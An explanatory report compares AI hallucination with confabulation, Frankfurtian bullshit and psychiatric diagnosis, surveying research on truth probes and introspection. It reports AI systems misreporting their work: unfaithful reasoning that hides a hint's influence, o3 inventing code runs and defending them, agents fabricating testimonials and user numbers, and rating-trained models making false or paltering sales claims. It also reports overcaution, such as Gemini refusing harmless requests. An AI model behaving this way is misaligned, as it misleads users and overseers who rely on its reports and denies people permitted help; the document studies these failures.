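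Belief is harder to leave out of the analogy, because people who confabulate, unlike liars, believe what they say. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) proposes a test for this kind of sincerity in models. It defines honesty as agreement between a model's statements and its beliefs, and accuracy as agreement between those beliefs and the facts. The test treats the answer a model gives without pressure as its belief, then checks whether the model contradicts that answer when it has an incentive to lie. A model that always repeats the same misconception would count as honest. But DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai, which suggests that it had no settled belief to be honest or dishonest about.

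The comparison with a failed check has direct experimental support. Claude 3.5 Haiku normally declined to answer a question about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers activated the features that normally indicate a known answer, and Claude then consistently answered that Batkin plays chess. In ordinary use, though, the check fails because training never made it fully reliable, not because something damaged it, so a young child who confabulates may be a closer match than a patient.

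### Gaps and leading questions

A useful analogy should predict when models make errors. The analogy with confabulation predicts errors when a model lacks knowledge, answers a leading question, or gives an account of its own behaviour.

The first prediction holds for birthdays and little-known people, even in some detail. Patients with Korsakoff's syndrome often report real memories from the wrong time. Similarly, Ravichander and colleagues found that many of the nonexistent software packages in models' code had real names from somebody's private project. But the analogy gives no reason to expect models to repeat common misconceptions.

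Leading questions are a traditional way to provoke confabulation. A doctor asks a patient whether they met at a party last week, and the patient agrees and describes the party. Models have similarly confirmed a "famous meeting" between Nietzsche and Watt that never happened. The analogy predicts that leading questions will mislead models, but this prediction has become less reliable. In Fan and colleagues' tests, models declined questions about invented works more often than questions about real but obscure ones. Queen and Zou found that newer models mostly keep a correct answer when a user challenges it.

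### Whether confabulated text has value

In *Confabulation*, Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024) defend confabulated output. They describe confabulation as an impulse to shape the available information into a coherent story, even when details are missing. People use stories to understand events and to persuade each other, so removing this tendency might also make models worse at communicating.

To support this, they trained a classifier to recognise stories and used it to give each reply in three collections of dialogue a score between 0 and 1.

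| Collection | Average score, unsupported replies | Average score, supported replies |
|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | 0.620 | 0.518 |
| BEGIN | 0.658 | 0.561 |
| HaluEval | 0.655 | 0.638 |

Unsupported replies resembled stories more than supported ones did in all three datasets, but only HaluEval consists of ChatGPT's output, and the difference there is about a tenth of a standard deviation. People wrote the original replies in FaithDial. In a statistical model of FaithDial and BEGIN, a 0.1 increase in story score was associated with an increase of only about 6.5 percent in the odds that a reply was unsupported. Sui and colleagues also found that replies with higher story scores were more coherent, but the score explained very little of the variation in coherence (a pseudo R² of 0.004).

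Invention is useful when someone asks for fiction. The data don't show that a model must answer factual questions falsely to write good stories, and a true account can also be a story.

### Explanations that leave out the cause

The analogy is closest for the third prediction, that models will give false accounts of their own behaviour. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their own actions using common theories about why anyone would act that way. That would explain why observers who only hear about a situation often suggest the same reasons as the people who were in it.

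Lindsey and colleagues found something similar when they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the approximate size of the sum while another works out its last digit, and the two combine to give 95. But when a user asked how it got the answer, Claude described the school method of adding 6 and 9, writing 5 and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing the calculations. Claude extrapolated its explanation from text, much as the shoppers drew their reasons from common ideas about stockings.

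On harder problems, the written steps themselves can be false. When asked for the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of it. Their method captures only part of the model's activity, so this alone doesn't prove that no calculation took place. The researchers also found that Claude, when given a hint about the answer, sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead to it.

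Researchers can test a model's explanations of its answers without looking inside the network by biasing its prompts. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice problems, preceded by worked examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new problems, and across the biases the team tested, accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent. The team read 426 explanations that supported a biased answer and found only one that mentioned the bias.

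Reasoning models are better at reporting what influenced their answers. In 2025 a team at Anthropic added hints to exam questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its reasoning 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 percent of the time.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 reasoning models with published weights. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints that pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, the model switched to the answer the hint suggested. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning acknowledged depending on the hint. It found that 69.7 percent did, ranging from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The size of the model made little difference, but the kind of hint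 made a large one:

| Hint | Reasoning that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| A tag in the question contains this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% |

DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8 percent, almost twice the earlier figure. Young attributes this to more obvious hints, a possible update to the model and a less strict judge. The method of judging has a large effect. A second method, which first searched the reasoning for words such as "professor", put the rate for the professor hint at 97.3 percent instead of 53.9. But reasoning can mention the professor without acknowledging that the hint influenced the answer, just as the shoppers knew where the stockings were and denied that the position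 mattered.

Young also used a simple keyword search to compare the models' reasoning with the final answers users would see. The hint appeared in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning but only 28.6 percent of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. The confabulation analogy fits this gap badly, because people who confabulate don't know the real cause of their choice, while these models had just written about the hint.

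Models can also reason unfaithfully without a planted hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that give the same answer to two opposite questions and support it with different arguments. A model might answer "yes" both when asked whether river A is longer than river B and when asked whether B is longer than A. Reasoning models did this less often, but still did it.

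### Actions that never happened

In April 2025 Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, reported that an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 often claimed to have run code, although it could not do so in the test. In one conversation it claimed to have run the code on a 2021 MacBook Pro and copied the results into its answer. When users questioned such claims, it often defended them with more invented details.

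A programmer could truthfully have written the same sentences, so training text contains many examples of them. Transluce suggested another cause that resembles memory loss. OpenAI's software discarded o3's reasoning after each answer, so o3 no longer had the record when a user asked how it had reached an earlier result. It filled the gap by describing the kind of thing a person would have done.

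Halstead and Westover interpret similar behaviour as deception. They asked o3-mini, a smaller model in the series, to execute code exactly as written because the result mattered. They report that such requests often led it to claim a result it had not worked out, and that its reasoning showed an intention to deceive. They think OpenAI's safety training might have caused this, but they also suggest other explanations and experiments to distinguish between them. If they are right, "confabulation" is the wrong word for these cases, because confabulation involves no intention to deceive. However, the model also generated the reasoning, which may be no more accurate than its other accounts of itself.

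Agents that send emails provide a less ambiguous example. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes Claude models that invented testimonials and user numbers to promote their work. The reasoning behind the numbers was one line, "User growth/traction metrics to demonstrate relevance". That line gives a reason for wanting impressive figures rather than a mistaken memory of having seen some. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote seven emails in the same exercise, all truthful.

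OpenAI has since reduced false claims of this kind. In August 2025 it reported that its monitoring flagged deception in 4.8 percent of o3's responses to realistic requests, compared with 2.1 percent of responses from GPT-5 with reasoning.

### Reports of internal states

If a model's accounts of itself are only common theories learned from text, another model should be able to describe it equally well. Tests of this have had mixed results. According to *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), models trained to predict their own behaviour do so better than other models trained on the same behaviour. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models judged whether sentences were grammatical, and a model's judgements matched the probabilities it gave the sentences no better than other models' judgements did.

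Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested a model's self-reports by altering its internal activity. He recorded the activity when the model was about to discuss a certain word, subtracted the average for other words, and added the resulting pattern to the model's activity in an unrelated conversation. He then asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the word about 20 percent of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one.

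Another of his experiments closely resembles choice blindness. He asked the model what word a sentence brought to mind, but inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", as its answer. When he asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. If he had also added the pattern for "bread" while the model was reading the sentence, it was more likely to accept the word as its own, and it made up a reason for having thought of it. Adding the pattern after the answer didn't have this effect, so the model's claim to have intended the word depended on its earlier internal state.

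Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that detecting an injection shows self-knowledge. In Lindsey's test, a model could succeed by detecting that something was unusual, without recognizing that its internal activity had been changed. They therefore added trials with no injection but an unusual prompt, which told the model that it was obsessed with a certain topic. They used open models, since outsiders can't alter Claude's internal activity. Llama-3.1-70B did well on the original test but often classed the unusual prompts as injections. When it could answer that the prompt, its activity or neither had been changed, it performed close to chance.

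*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) argues for a stronger interpretation. It agrees that models may first detect an anomaly, but presents evidence that later processing regulates whether they report it. If so, the report is more than an automatic reaction to the disturbance.

A model can also contain information about its own state that doesn't appear in its answers. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), by Emilio Ferrara, reports more than 78,000 measurements on small models after part of their computation was altered. Simple classifiers could recover information about the alteration from the models' internal activity even when the models' reports were unreliable.

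Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) tracked this gap during training in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*. They gave OLMo 3, an open model with 32 billion parameters, nine numbered sentences, disturbed its internal activity at one of them, and asked it which one. Early in pretraining, a classifier reading the model's internal activity identified the sentence 98.3 percent of the time, while the model's own answers were right 11.1 percent of the time, the same as guessing. At that stage the model resembled the split-brain patient, whose right hemisphere had seen the snow but couldn't pass that information to the left hemisphere, which controlled speech.

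By the end of pretraining, the model itself answered correctly 89.6 percent of the time, but only 37.7 percent when the disturbance entered a few layers later. The classifier did better than chance even on a network with random weights, so Rubin and colleagues caution that locating a disturbance may be easy, and that success at it may be weak evidence that a model can explain its reasoning.

Training can also improve models' reports about their own decisions. Lindsey describes work by Dillon Plunkett and colleagues, who trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices using randomly generated weights for different attributes. The models could then report those weights fairly accurately without seeing their own choices, and further training made the reports more accurate.

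## The claim that language models produce bullshit

Some philosophers think it is too generous to compare chatbots with people who confabulate, because those people mean to tell the truth and chatbots don't. They call chatbots' output "bullshit", in the sense the philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the word in his 1986 essay *On Bullshit*.

### Frankfurt's liar and bullshitter

According to Frankfurt, a liar has to pay attention to what he takes to be the truth, because he wants to lead people away from it. A bullshitter says whatever serves his purpose, without caring whether it is true, and sometimes it is. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes a passage in which Frankfurt explains that the bullshitter hides this indifference. Fisher (2024) gives the example of a politician who tells a town's residents that they are what makes it wonderful. He neither knows nor cares whether this is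 true, as long as they think he is sincere.

*Learning from AI's Bullshit* (Landes, 2025) illustrates the difference between lying and bullshitting with a friend who wants people to think he is an insomniac. Suppose he says he slept three hours. If you know that he always understates his sleep, you can infer that he slept longer. If he has no idea how long he slept and says three hours because it sounds low, you learn nothing about how long he slept. Someone who knows a liar's habits can work backwards from his statements because they depend on the truth, unlike a bullshitter's.

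### The argument of Hicks, Humphries and Slater

In April 2023 the biologists Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu applied Frankfurt's term "bullshit" to chatbots in the Undark article *ChatGPT Isn’t ‘Hallucinating.’ It’s Bullshitting*. They preferred "confabulation" to "hallucination", but objected that both words imply a malfunction. If ChatGPT says that 2.5 billion people live on Mars, they argued, it is working as designed. Bullshitting seems to require an intention, which a program may lack, so they attributed the intention to ChatGPT's developers, who built it to impress users without taking care that its output was true. The linguist Mark Liberman called this "Frankfurtian bullshit by proxy" on Language Log.

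Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, philosophers at the University of Glasgow, published the best-known version of the argument in 2024. It has four premises:

1. Developers design a language model to produce convincing, human-like text by estimating which words are likely to come next. They don't design it to represent the world.
2. ChatGPT either has intentions or has none. If it has none, it doesn't intend to convey the truth. If it has some, they come from its design, so it aims to be convincing and not to be accurate.
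3. Either way, it is indifferent to whether its output is true.
4. Any utterance made with indifference to its truth is bullshit.

The claim that language models produce bullshit applies to their true sentences as well as their false ones. Hicks and colleagues accept that likely sentences are true more often than chance, but they point out that the same goes for much of what human bullshitters say.

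One objection is that a rock is also indifferent to the truth, but people don't call it a bullshitter. Hicks and colleagues answer that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces sentences that look like assertions. ChatGPT also differs from a pen, which writes only the words a person chooses.

Hicks and colleagues distinguish two kinds of bullshit. "Hard" bullshit is intended to mislead the audience about what the speaker is up to, and "soft" bullshit is not. Humphries says in *Distinction Between Soft Bullshit and Hard Bullshit* that Frankfurt sometimes seems to mean one and sometimes the other. Hicks and colleagues are confident that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind, but they are more tentative about the hard kind. They argue that ChatGPT's function is to imitate a human conversation partner, and that training shaped it for that function much as breeding shapes an animal. If such a function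 counts as an intention, ChatGPT is trying to pass for something with beliefs and goals of its own. They admit that this argument depends on controversial views about the mind.

They reject "lying" because a liar says something he believes to be false to make someone else believe it, which requires some concern with what is true. *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, in Scientific American, uses Macbeth's vision of a dagger to explain the objection to "hallucinating". Macbeth's eyes normally show him the world, but they fail when he sees the dagger. ChatGPT has no ability to perceive the world that could fail in this way, and it produces false sentences by the same process as true ones.

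Hicks and colleagues also thought that the word "hallucination" suggested the wrong remedy, which was to connect the model to real sources. They argued that this had not worked well, because a model uses a database only to make its text more convincing. That argument has held up poorly, since web search halved Claude Opus 4.5's error rate in Fan and colleagues' HalluHard test. But models still attributed many claims to research papers that did not support them, which is closer to what Hicks and colleagues would have expected.

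### Objections and replies

David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan objected in 2025 that this use of the word covers everything a model produces. Wyatt's *Output first* illustrates the problem with two cases. In one, ChatGPT lists five philosophy articles that do not exist. In the other, Claude reviews a draft paper and finds real flaws that its author had missed. If all output is bullshit, the word applies equally to the invented list and the useful review.

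Hicks and colleagues could reply that they are describing how the text is produced, and that even a true statement needs checking if it was produced without regard for the truth. This is a reasonable warning for someone who has never used a chatbot. But it doesn't help a user decide which sentence to doubt and, like Pearson's broad sense of "hallucination", it gives developers nothing to measure.

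Gunkel and Coghlan prefer to judge the output itself, and call it bullshit if it is, for example, false, exaggerated or shallow. Wyatt proposes a more exact test, under which an assertion offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if it doesn't advance any of the inquiry's aims. He borrows an example from the philosopher Florian Cova, in which a diner asks what a dish is and the waiter describes sardines in oil as the "Prince of the Seas in his Sauce of the Fruits of Provence". The waiter's answer is bullshit under Wyatt's test, but so is a careful forecast of tomorrow's rain that turns out to be wrong. The test therefore doesn't distinguish bullshit from an honest mistake, although that distinction was the reason for borrowing Frankfurt's word.

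Fisher asks whether something without a mind can be indifferent. Hicks and colleagues think that lacking any attitude to the truth counts as indifference. Fisher replies that a program without intentions may not be saying anything. Wind in the trees can make a sound like "shhh", but it isn't telling anyone to be quiet. She therefore defines bullshitting by a missing procedure instead of a missing attitude. A program engages in "mindless bullshitting" if it answers a factual question without having assessed whether the answer is true.

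Under this definition, a model can stop bullshitting. In October 2023 Fisher asked ChatGPT to describe the time John Major, a former British prime minister, fell into a pond. She knew of no such event, but the response dated it to the summer of 1992 and described him climbing out soaked and smiling. In November the same prompt produced a reply that there was no record of the incident. Other users could still get invented versions, so the change may have been chance. Fisher argues that a model that checked its answers against outside sources would no longer be bullshitting, even if the sources were poor and the answers sometimes false.

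It is hard to decide what counts as assessing an answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku's circuit for known names responds to how familiar a name is, not to whether a particular statement about that person is true. A model that searches the web may find a real paper and then make up its contents. One reply can therefore contain some claims that the model checked and others that it didn't, so Fisher's definition works best when applied to single claims.

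In *On bullshit, large language models, and the need to curb your enthusiasm* (2025), Tigard also asks what it means to call bullshit on a program, and when it is a good idea to do so. In *Has the world gone botshit crazy?* (2025), Routledge argues that Fisher, Tigard, and Gunkel and Coghlan all fail to answer Hicks and colleagues fully on their own terms. He sets out his own objections more briefly in *ChatGPT is not bullshit* (2025). He argues that a bullshitter disregards the truth because of an ulterior motive. An actor rehearsing a script doesn't care whether his lines are true either, but he isn't bullshitting. Chatbots have no ulterior motive, so he concludes that the concept doesn't apply to them.

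The actor is an imperfect comparison, because everyone knows that he is acting, while a chatbot's answer looks sincere. Defenders of the term could also, like Bergstrom and Ogbunu, attribute the motive to the company that built the chatbot. But then the claim depends on how much care the company took over accuracy, which varies between companies and has changed since 2023.

Routledge also compares a language model to a compass. A compass responds only to the Earth's magnetic field, yet it helps people find geographic north. Similarly, the most probable word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" is also the one that makes the sentence true. Hicks and colleagues allowed for this kind of accuracy but treated it as incidental. The comparison is a good reply because it shows that an indirect connection to the truth can be reliable. It also suggests that the connection will fail when the training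 text lacks the relevant information. The text mentions *Romeo and Juliet* very often, but it may contain nothing about Adam Kalai's birthday.

The metaphor has two further problems under Pantsar and Fabry's tests. One test is whether the source of a metaphor is clear, and philosophers disagree about what bullshit is. Fisher lists rival definitions, including speaking without adequate evidence and speaking with too little concern for the audience. Another test is whether the source and target are too different. A human bullshitter could care about the truth but doesn't, whereas it is doubtful that a language model could care about anything, as Gunkel and Coghlan also point out.

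### Whether models represent truth

Hicks and colleagues infer from the training task that language models are indifferent to truth. But a system can come to keep track of truth without being explicitly trained to. Natural selection favored animals that survived and reproduced, and many became good at detecting food and predators because this helped them do so. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann argue that keeping track of truth might similarly help a model predict text, though experiments are needed to find out whether models do this.

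To investigate whether a language model internally distinguishes true statements from false ones, researchers usually train a probe, a small classifier, on the model's internal activity. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell gave language models true and false statements about subjects such as cities, animals and chemical elements. They trained a probe on all the subjects except one and tested it on the one left out. Its average accuracy was between 71 and 83 percent, depending on the model, compared with about 50 percent for guessing.

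Levinstein and Herrmann then tested such probes on negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Accuracy fell to roughly the level of guessing, so the probes had evidently learned something other than truth. In *Truth is Universal* (2024), Lennart Bürger and colleagues found one pattern of activity that separates true from false statements in general, and another that reverses when a statement contains a "not". Their explanation was that a probe trained only on positive statements mixes the two. A probe that took both into account was 94 percent accurate.

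A probe might also detect only how probable a sentence is as text. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark examined this in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023). In some of their sets of negated statements, the false ones were on average more probable than the true ones, yet the probes could still tell them apart. When they altered the activity of Llama 2 models along the direction they had found, the models classed false statements as true and true ones as false, so the models were using this information to judge statements.

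It is unclear how general the signal is. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad et al., 2025) found that probes trained to detect errors in models' answers on one kind of task often worked poorly on another. This suggests that models have several narrower signals rather than a single one for truth. Most of these experiments also use simple statements whose truth or falsity is undisputed, so a probe could be detecting whether most of the training text affirms a statement. Such statements are usually true, but some are common misconceptions.

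Other experiments test whether models can predict which of their answers are right. In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had models propose an answer and then estimate the probability that it was true. Large models' estimates were fairly well calibrated when the question had a suitable format. The team also trained models to predict, before proposing an answer, whether they would answer a question correctly. These predictions partly generalized to new kinds of question, but were less well calibrated there.

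In *No Answer Needed* (2025), Iván Vicente Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues examined a model's activity after it had processed a question but before it wrote anything. A probe trained on trivia questions predicted which answers would be right on other sets of factual questions, and its predictions were more accurate than the models' stated confidence. It did badly on mathematics, perhaps because a correct answer there depends on steps the model hasn't yet taken.

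Models also fail to use some of the information a probe can find in them. Zorik Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, sampled up to 1,000 answers per question from three open models. They measured how often the right answers ranked above the wrong ones, first by the probability the model gave them and then by a probe's score. On average, the probe's rankings revealed about 40 percent more knowledge than the model's probabilities did. For some questions, the probe ranked the right answer first although the model had never produced it in 1,000 tries. Nguyen and colleagues' models likewise contained more information about when to abstain than they used.

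### Representing truth and being moved by it

Finding information about truth inside a language model with a probe doesn't refute the charge that the model is indifferent to truth, because Frankfurt's bullshitter may also know the facts. The charge depends on whether that information affects what the model says. Similarly, a thermometer registers a room's temperature but helps keep the room warm only if it is connected to the heating.

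The information inside a language model affects its answers to some extent, but the effect can be much weaker than it needs to be. In Nguyen and colleagues' models, the internal preference for answering tended to be stronger for answerable questions, and it nearly always determined whether the model answered. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues shifted the internal activity of Alpaca, a small chat model, in a direction associated with true answers while it was writing. Its share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, rose from 32.5 to 65.1 percent. Alpaca had therefore contained useful information that normally had too little influence on its answers.

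Training can also weaken this influence. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning from human feedback builds in indifference to truth, because it rewards fluency, helpfulness and tone, none of which requires a statement to be true. This is too sweeping, since raters do mark down errors they notice. But they miss some, so they can still give a pleasing falsehood a high rating.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of such training on two small models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. Each model played a shop assistant who could see details of three products that the customer couldn't. The customer asked for a feature, such as an OLED screen. The table shows how often Llama-3-8b claimed that the cheapest product had the feature.

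| What the assistant's information showed | Before training on ratings | After |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Liang and colleagues also gave the models multiple-choice questions about each feature, to find out whether the models had become confused about the products. They took the probability of the first token of the answer as the model's "internal belief". These beliefs had changed much less than the models' claims, so the models had mostly stopped reporting what they could still work out.

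The team's "Bullshit Index" (BI) measures this gap:

BI = 1 − |r|, where r = (μ₁ − μ₀) ÷ σ × √(q(1 − q))

Here r is the correlation between beliefs and claims. μ₁ is the average belief for statements the model claims are true, and μ₀ is the average for those it claims are false. σ is the standard deviation of all beliefs, and q is the share of statements the model claims are true.

Suppose a model gives a 90 percent probability that each of five phones has 5G, and a 10 percent probability for each of five others. If it claims 5G for only the first five, r is 1 and the index is 0. If it always claims the opposite of its belief, r is −1 and the index is again 0, because its claims still depend on its beliefs. If it claims 5G for every phone except one of the unlikely five, r is 0.33 and the index is 0.67. Training on ratings raised the index by 0.285 on average.

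The index doesn't quite measure indifference in Frankfurt's sense. In the last example, the model makes four false claims about phones that it considers 90 percent likely to lack 5G. Many people would call this lying if a human seller did it. A speaker who tells the truth half the time and lies the other half could score 1, the maximum, while keeping track of the truth throughout. If a model claims that every phone has 5G, the correlation is undefined. The "internal belief" is only another answer from the same model in a different format, not a reading of the network's hidden activity.

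Liang and colleagues also used a language model to look for four kinds of misleading text. One was paltering, or misleading someone with true statements, for example by praising a fund's past returns and leaving out its risks. Paltering rose by 57.8 percent in the shop after training on ratings, and its harmful effect on customers' decisions nearly doubled. On a broader set of 2,400 scenarios, it rose by only 7.9 percent. The judgements are uncertain, since people who labelled the same texts agreed only slightly more often than chance (Krippendorff's α of 0.03 to 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement). The labels from the judging model matched the majority's in 70 to 90 percent of cases.

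In a further test, GPT-4o scored 0.987 on the index and GPT-4o-mini scored 0.952. These scores are weak evidence of almost complete indifference to truth, because the test included only products with a stated flaw. The models' beliefs about the flaws therefore had little reason to vary, and the index relies on a correlation, which needs variation. The correlations printed beside the scores are also about ten times too large. The one for GPT-4o-mini, −0.48, would give an index of 0.52 instead of 0.952. The shop experiment is better evidence, but it tested only two small models trained for customers' immediate satisfaction, so it doesn't show what every company's training does.

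### Models trained to be accurate or to abstain

The first premise of Hicks and colleagues' argument fairly describes pretraining, which scores a model only on how well it predicts the next token. It is less accurate for models that developers also train on questions with checkable answers. Training that rewards right answers, and rewards "I don't know" more than wrong ones, selects partly for accuracy. Ordinary right-or-wrong scoring also rewards accuracy, but it encourages a model to guess when it is uncertain.

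A model's answers can depend heavily on what it knows. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon answered questions on AA-Omniscience, it was right at least 95 percent of the time, excluding partly correct answers. The questions are hard, and abstaining at random would not have made the answers it did give more accurate, so Carbon must be using some signal of what it knows to decide when to answer.

Not caring about the truth can't be enough to make output bullshit, even though a defender of the bullshit claim could insist that Carbon still doesn't care. A calculator doesn't care either, and nobody calls its sums bullshit, because they depend reliably on the right answer. The remaining part of the claim is about how strongly a model's statements depend on the truth, which varies with the model, its training and the subject.

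That dependence is likely to be weakest where training rewards a pleasing answer and nothing checks whether it is true, as in sales talk or sycophantic praise. It is also weak when a model guesses at a fact it never learned. On the same test, Claude Fable 5.2 gave wrong answers to more than half of the questions it didn't get right. In some cases it may have guessed despite an internal signal that it didn't know, which comes close to soft bullshit. Other wrong answers may have been errors it had learned as thoroughly as any fact. Those aren't bullshit, just as a student isn't bullshitting when they repeat a wrong date from a textbook.

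## Psychiatric diagnoses and tests applied to AI models

Hallucination, confabulation and bullshit each compare one kind of output to one human failing. Some researchers borrow far more from psychiatry. They have compiled catalogues of disorders for AI systems, given chatbots the questionnaires that clinicians give to patients, and suggested trying out psychological treatments on language models before testing them on people. ("AI psychosis" is something else, an informal name for delusions in people who use chatbots.)

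### Catalogues of disorders

Before ChatGPT was released, Behzadan, Munir and Yampolskiy (2018) proposed treating harmful behaviour in AI systems as psychological disorders in *A Psychopathological Approach to Safety Engineering in AI and AGI*. They expected advanced systems to become too complex for engineers to prove in advance how those systems would behave. Psychiatrists have a similar problem with the brain but can still diagnose and treat patients.

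Behzadan and colleagues drew many of their examples from programs that learn by trial and error to collect numerical rewards. They likened it to addiction when such a program finds a way to keep collecting rewards without achieving what its designers wanted. As treatment, they suggested retraining the program in controlled situations, as in behavioural therapy, or manipulating its reward signal from outside, as with medication. They also wanted a machine version of the DSM, the American Psychiatric Association's manual of mental disorders. The paper proposes research but reports no experiments.

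Watson and Hessami's *Psychopathia Machinalis* (2025) is close to such a manual. It lists 32 dysfunctions in seven groups, most with both an English and a Latin name. To count as a dysfunction, a pattern of behaviour must persist, seriously impair the system's function or its agreement with human intentions, and have a plausible cause specific to AI. Inventing facts is listed as "synthetic confabulation", or *Confabulatio Simulata*.

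Another entry is Hypertrophic Superego Syndrome, in which a model is so rigidly concerned with morality that it can no longer do its job. Watson and Hessami attribute this to overly aggressive safety training. Their main text offers only general remedies for the disorders, under the name "therapeutic alignment". These remedies include training a model to examine its own answers and rewarding it for accepting correction.

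The syndrome is one of three diagnoses they offer for an incident in February 2024, when Google's Gemini drew Black and Asian people in response to requests for Vikings. Google gave a more specific explanation. It said it had tuned the generator to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests where a range made no sense. Separately, the model had become too cautious and was refusing harmless requests. The first problem calls for exceptions to the tuning and the second for fewer refusals, so an engineer who started from the diagnosis would still have to separate the two before fixing either.

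Watson and Hessami tested whether people could apply their categories consistently. Twelve colleagues read 20 short descriptions of incidents and chose one of three diagnoses for each. On average, 83.8 percent of them chose the most popular diagnosis. Random choices would have produced about 48 percent, rather than a third, because the most popular diagnosis is identified only after everyone has chosen. But the agreement is less impressive than it looks because several descriptions gave the answer away. One described a chatbot's alter ego as a "malicious twin persona", and the options included a disorder that "spawns a malicious 'evil twin' persona".

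People can also agree on an unhelpful label. Another description concerned a March 2023 bug that showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. One of the possible diagnoses was "Cross-Session Context Shunting", but the fault was in the software that stored temporary data for the website, not in the language model.

*M-CARE* (Jeong, 2026) applies the medical case report to AI models. Each report has 13 sections, including the model's version and instructions, alternative diagnoses and possible treatments, and grades the strength of the evidence from 1 to 4. Jeong sorts 20 cases mainly by where the cause lies, such as in the model's training or its instructions. Two models can invent facts for different reasons and so need different remedies.

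Case 4 is "Clarification Aversion Syndrome", the systematic avoidance of questions when an instruction is unclear. The subject was Hazel_OC, an AI agent that posted on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. In 30 days it received 312 instructions, 76 of them ambiguous. It never asked for clarification, and it got 54 percent of the ambiguous ones right. Redoing work after mistakes took the agent and its owner a combined 187 minutes, while asking would have taken about 35. The main proposed cause is training on human feedback, which supposedly teaches models that asking questions looks incompetent. The remedy was to add an instruction to ask, and nothing had to be redone over the next ten days.

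These figures all come from the agent's own reports, so Jeong gives the case the lowest grade of evidence. Even if they are accurate, the trial was too short to show that the remedy worked. About 35 of the 76 instructions went wrong, and 21 percent of those mistakes led to rework, which is about seven cases of rework in 30 days. At that rate, ten days without any rework would happen by chance about 9 percent of the time. Nobody tested the proposed cause, for example by comparing the model with a version that had no training on human feedback.

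An engineer could say that the agent guesses when an instruction is unclear, and that description already suggests telling it to ask for clarification. Calling the behavior a "syndrome" implies a distinct condition, for which there is little evidence. Jeong acknowledges that four of the conditions found in Hazel_OC may be aspects of a single one.

The best-supported case comes from a controlled experiment in which two copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with or betray each other. Without instructions on how to play, they cooperated about 95 percent of the time. When one was told to be aggressive and the other to be defensive, the rate fell to about 20 percent. Jeong calls this "Shell-Induced Behavioral Override", but it could equally be described as following instructions. The same kind of instruction had little effect in chess, which is a useful finding whatever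 the effect is called. Sorting cases by cause and grading the evidence are also useful, and neither requires medical vocabulary.

Both catalogues describe their terms as analogies. Watson and Hessami say that, as far as anyone can tell, machines do not suffer from mental illness in the human sense, which answers the objection that they take the terms literally. But an analogy also has to be useful, and they defend theirs as a way to recognise patterns, talk about them and anticipate new ones. The strongest evidence of this usefulness would be a failure that somebody predicted from human psychiatry, that no technical description had suggested, and that engineers later found. Neither catalogue offers a clear example.

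Psychiatrists classify most disorders by their symptoms largely because they don't know the causes, but engineers can often find the cause of a model's failure. When ChatGPT began writing nonsense in February 2024, OpenAI traced the problem to a bug in the step that chooses tokens, which no diagnosis based on symptoms would have identified. A medical name can still be memorable, as "model autophagy disorder" was for image models trained on generated pictures.

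### A dementia test for chatbots

For *Age against the machine*, published in the medical journal BMJ in December 2024, Dayan, Uliel and Koplewitz gave the Montreal Cognitive Assessment to two versions of ChatGPT, two of Gemini, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Doctors use this short test to look for early signs of dementia. Its tasks include drawing a clock, naming animals and recalling five words. The maximum score is 30, and 26 or more usually counts as normal.

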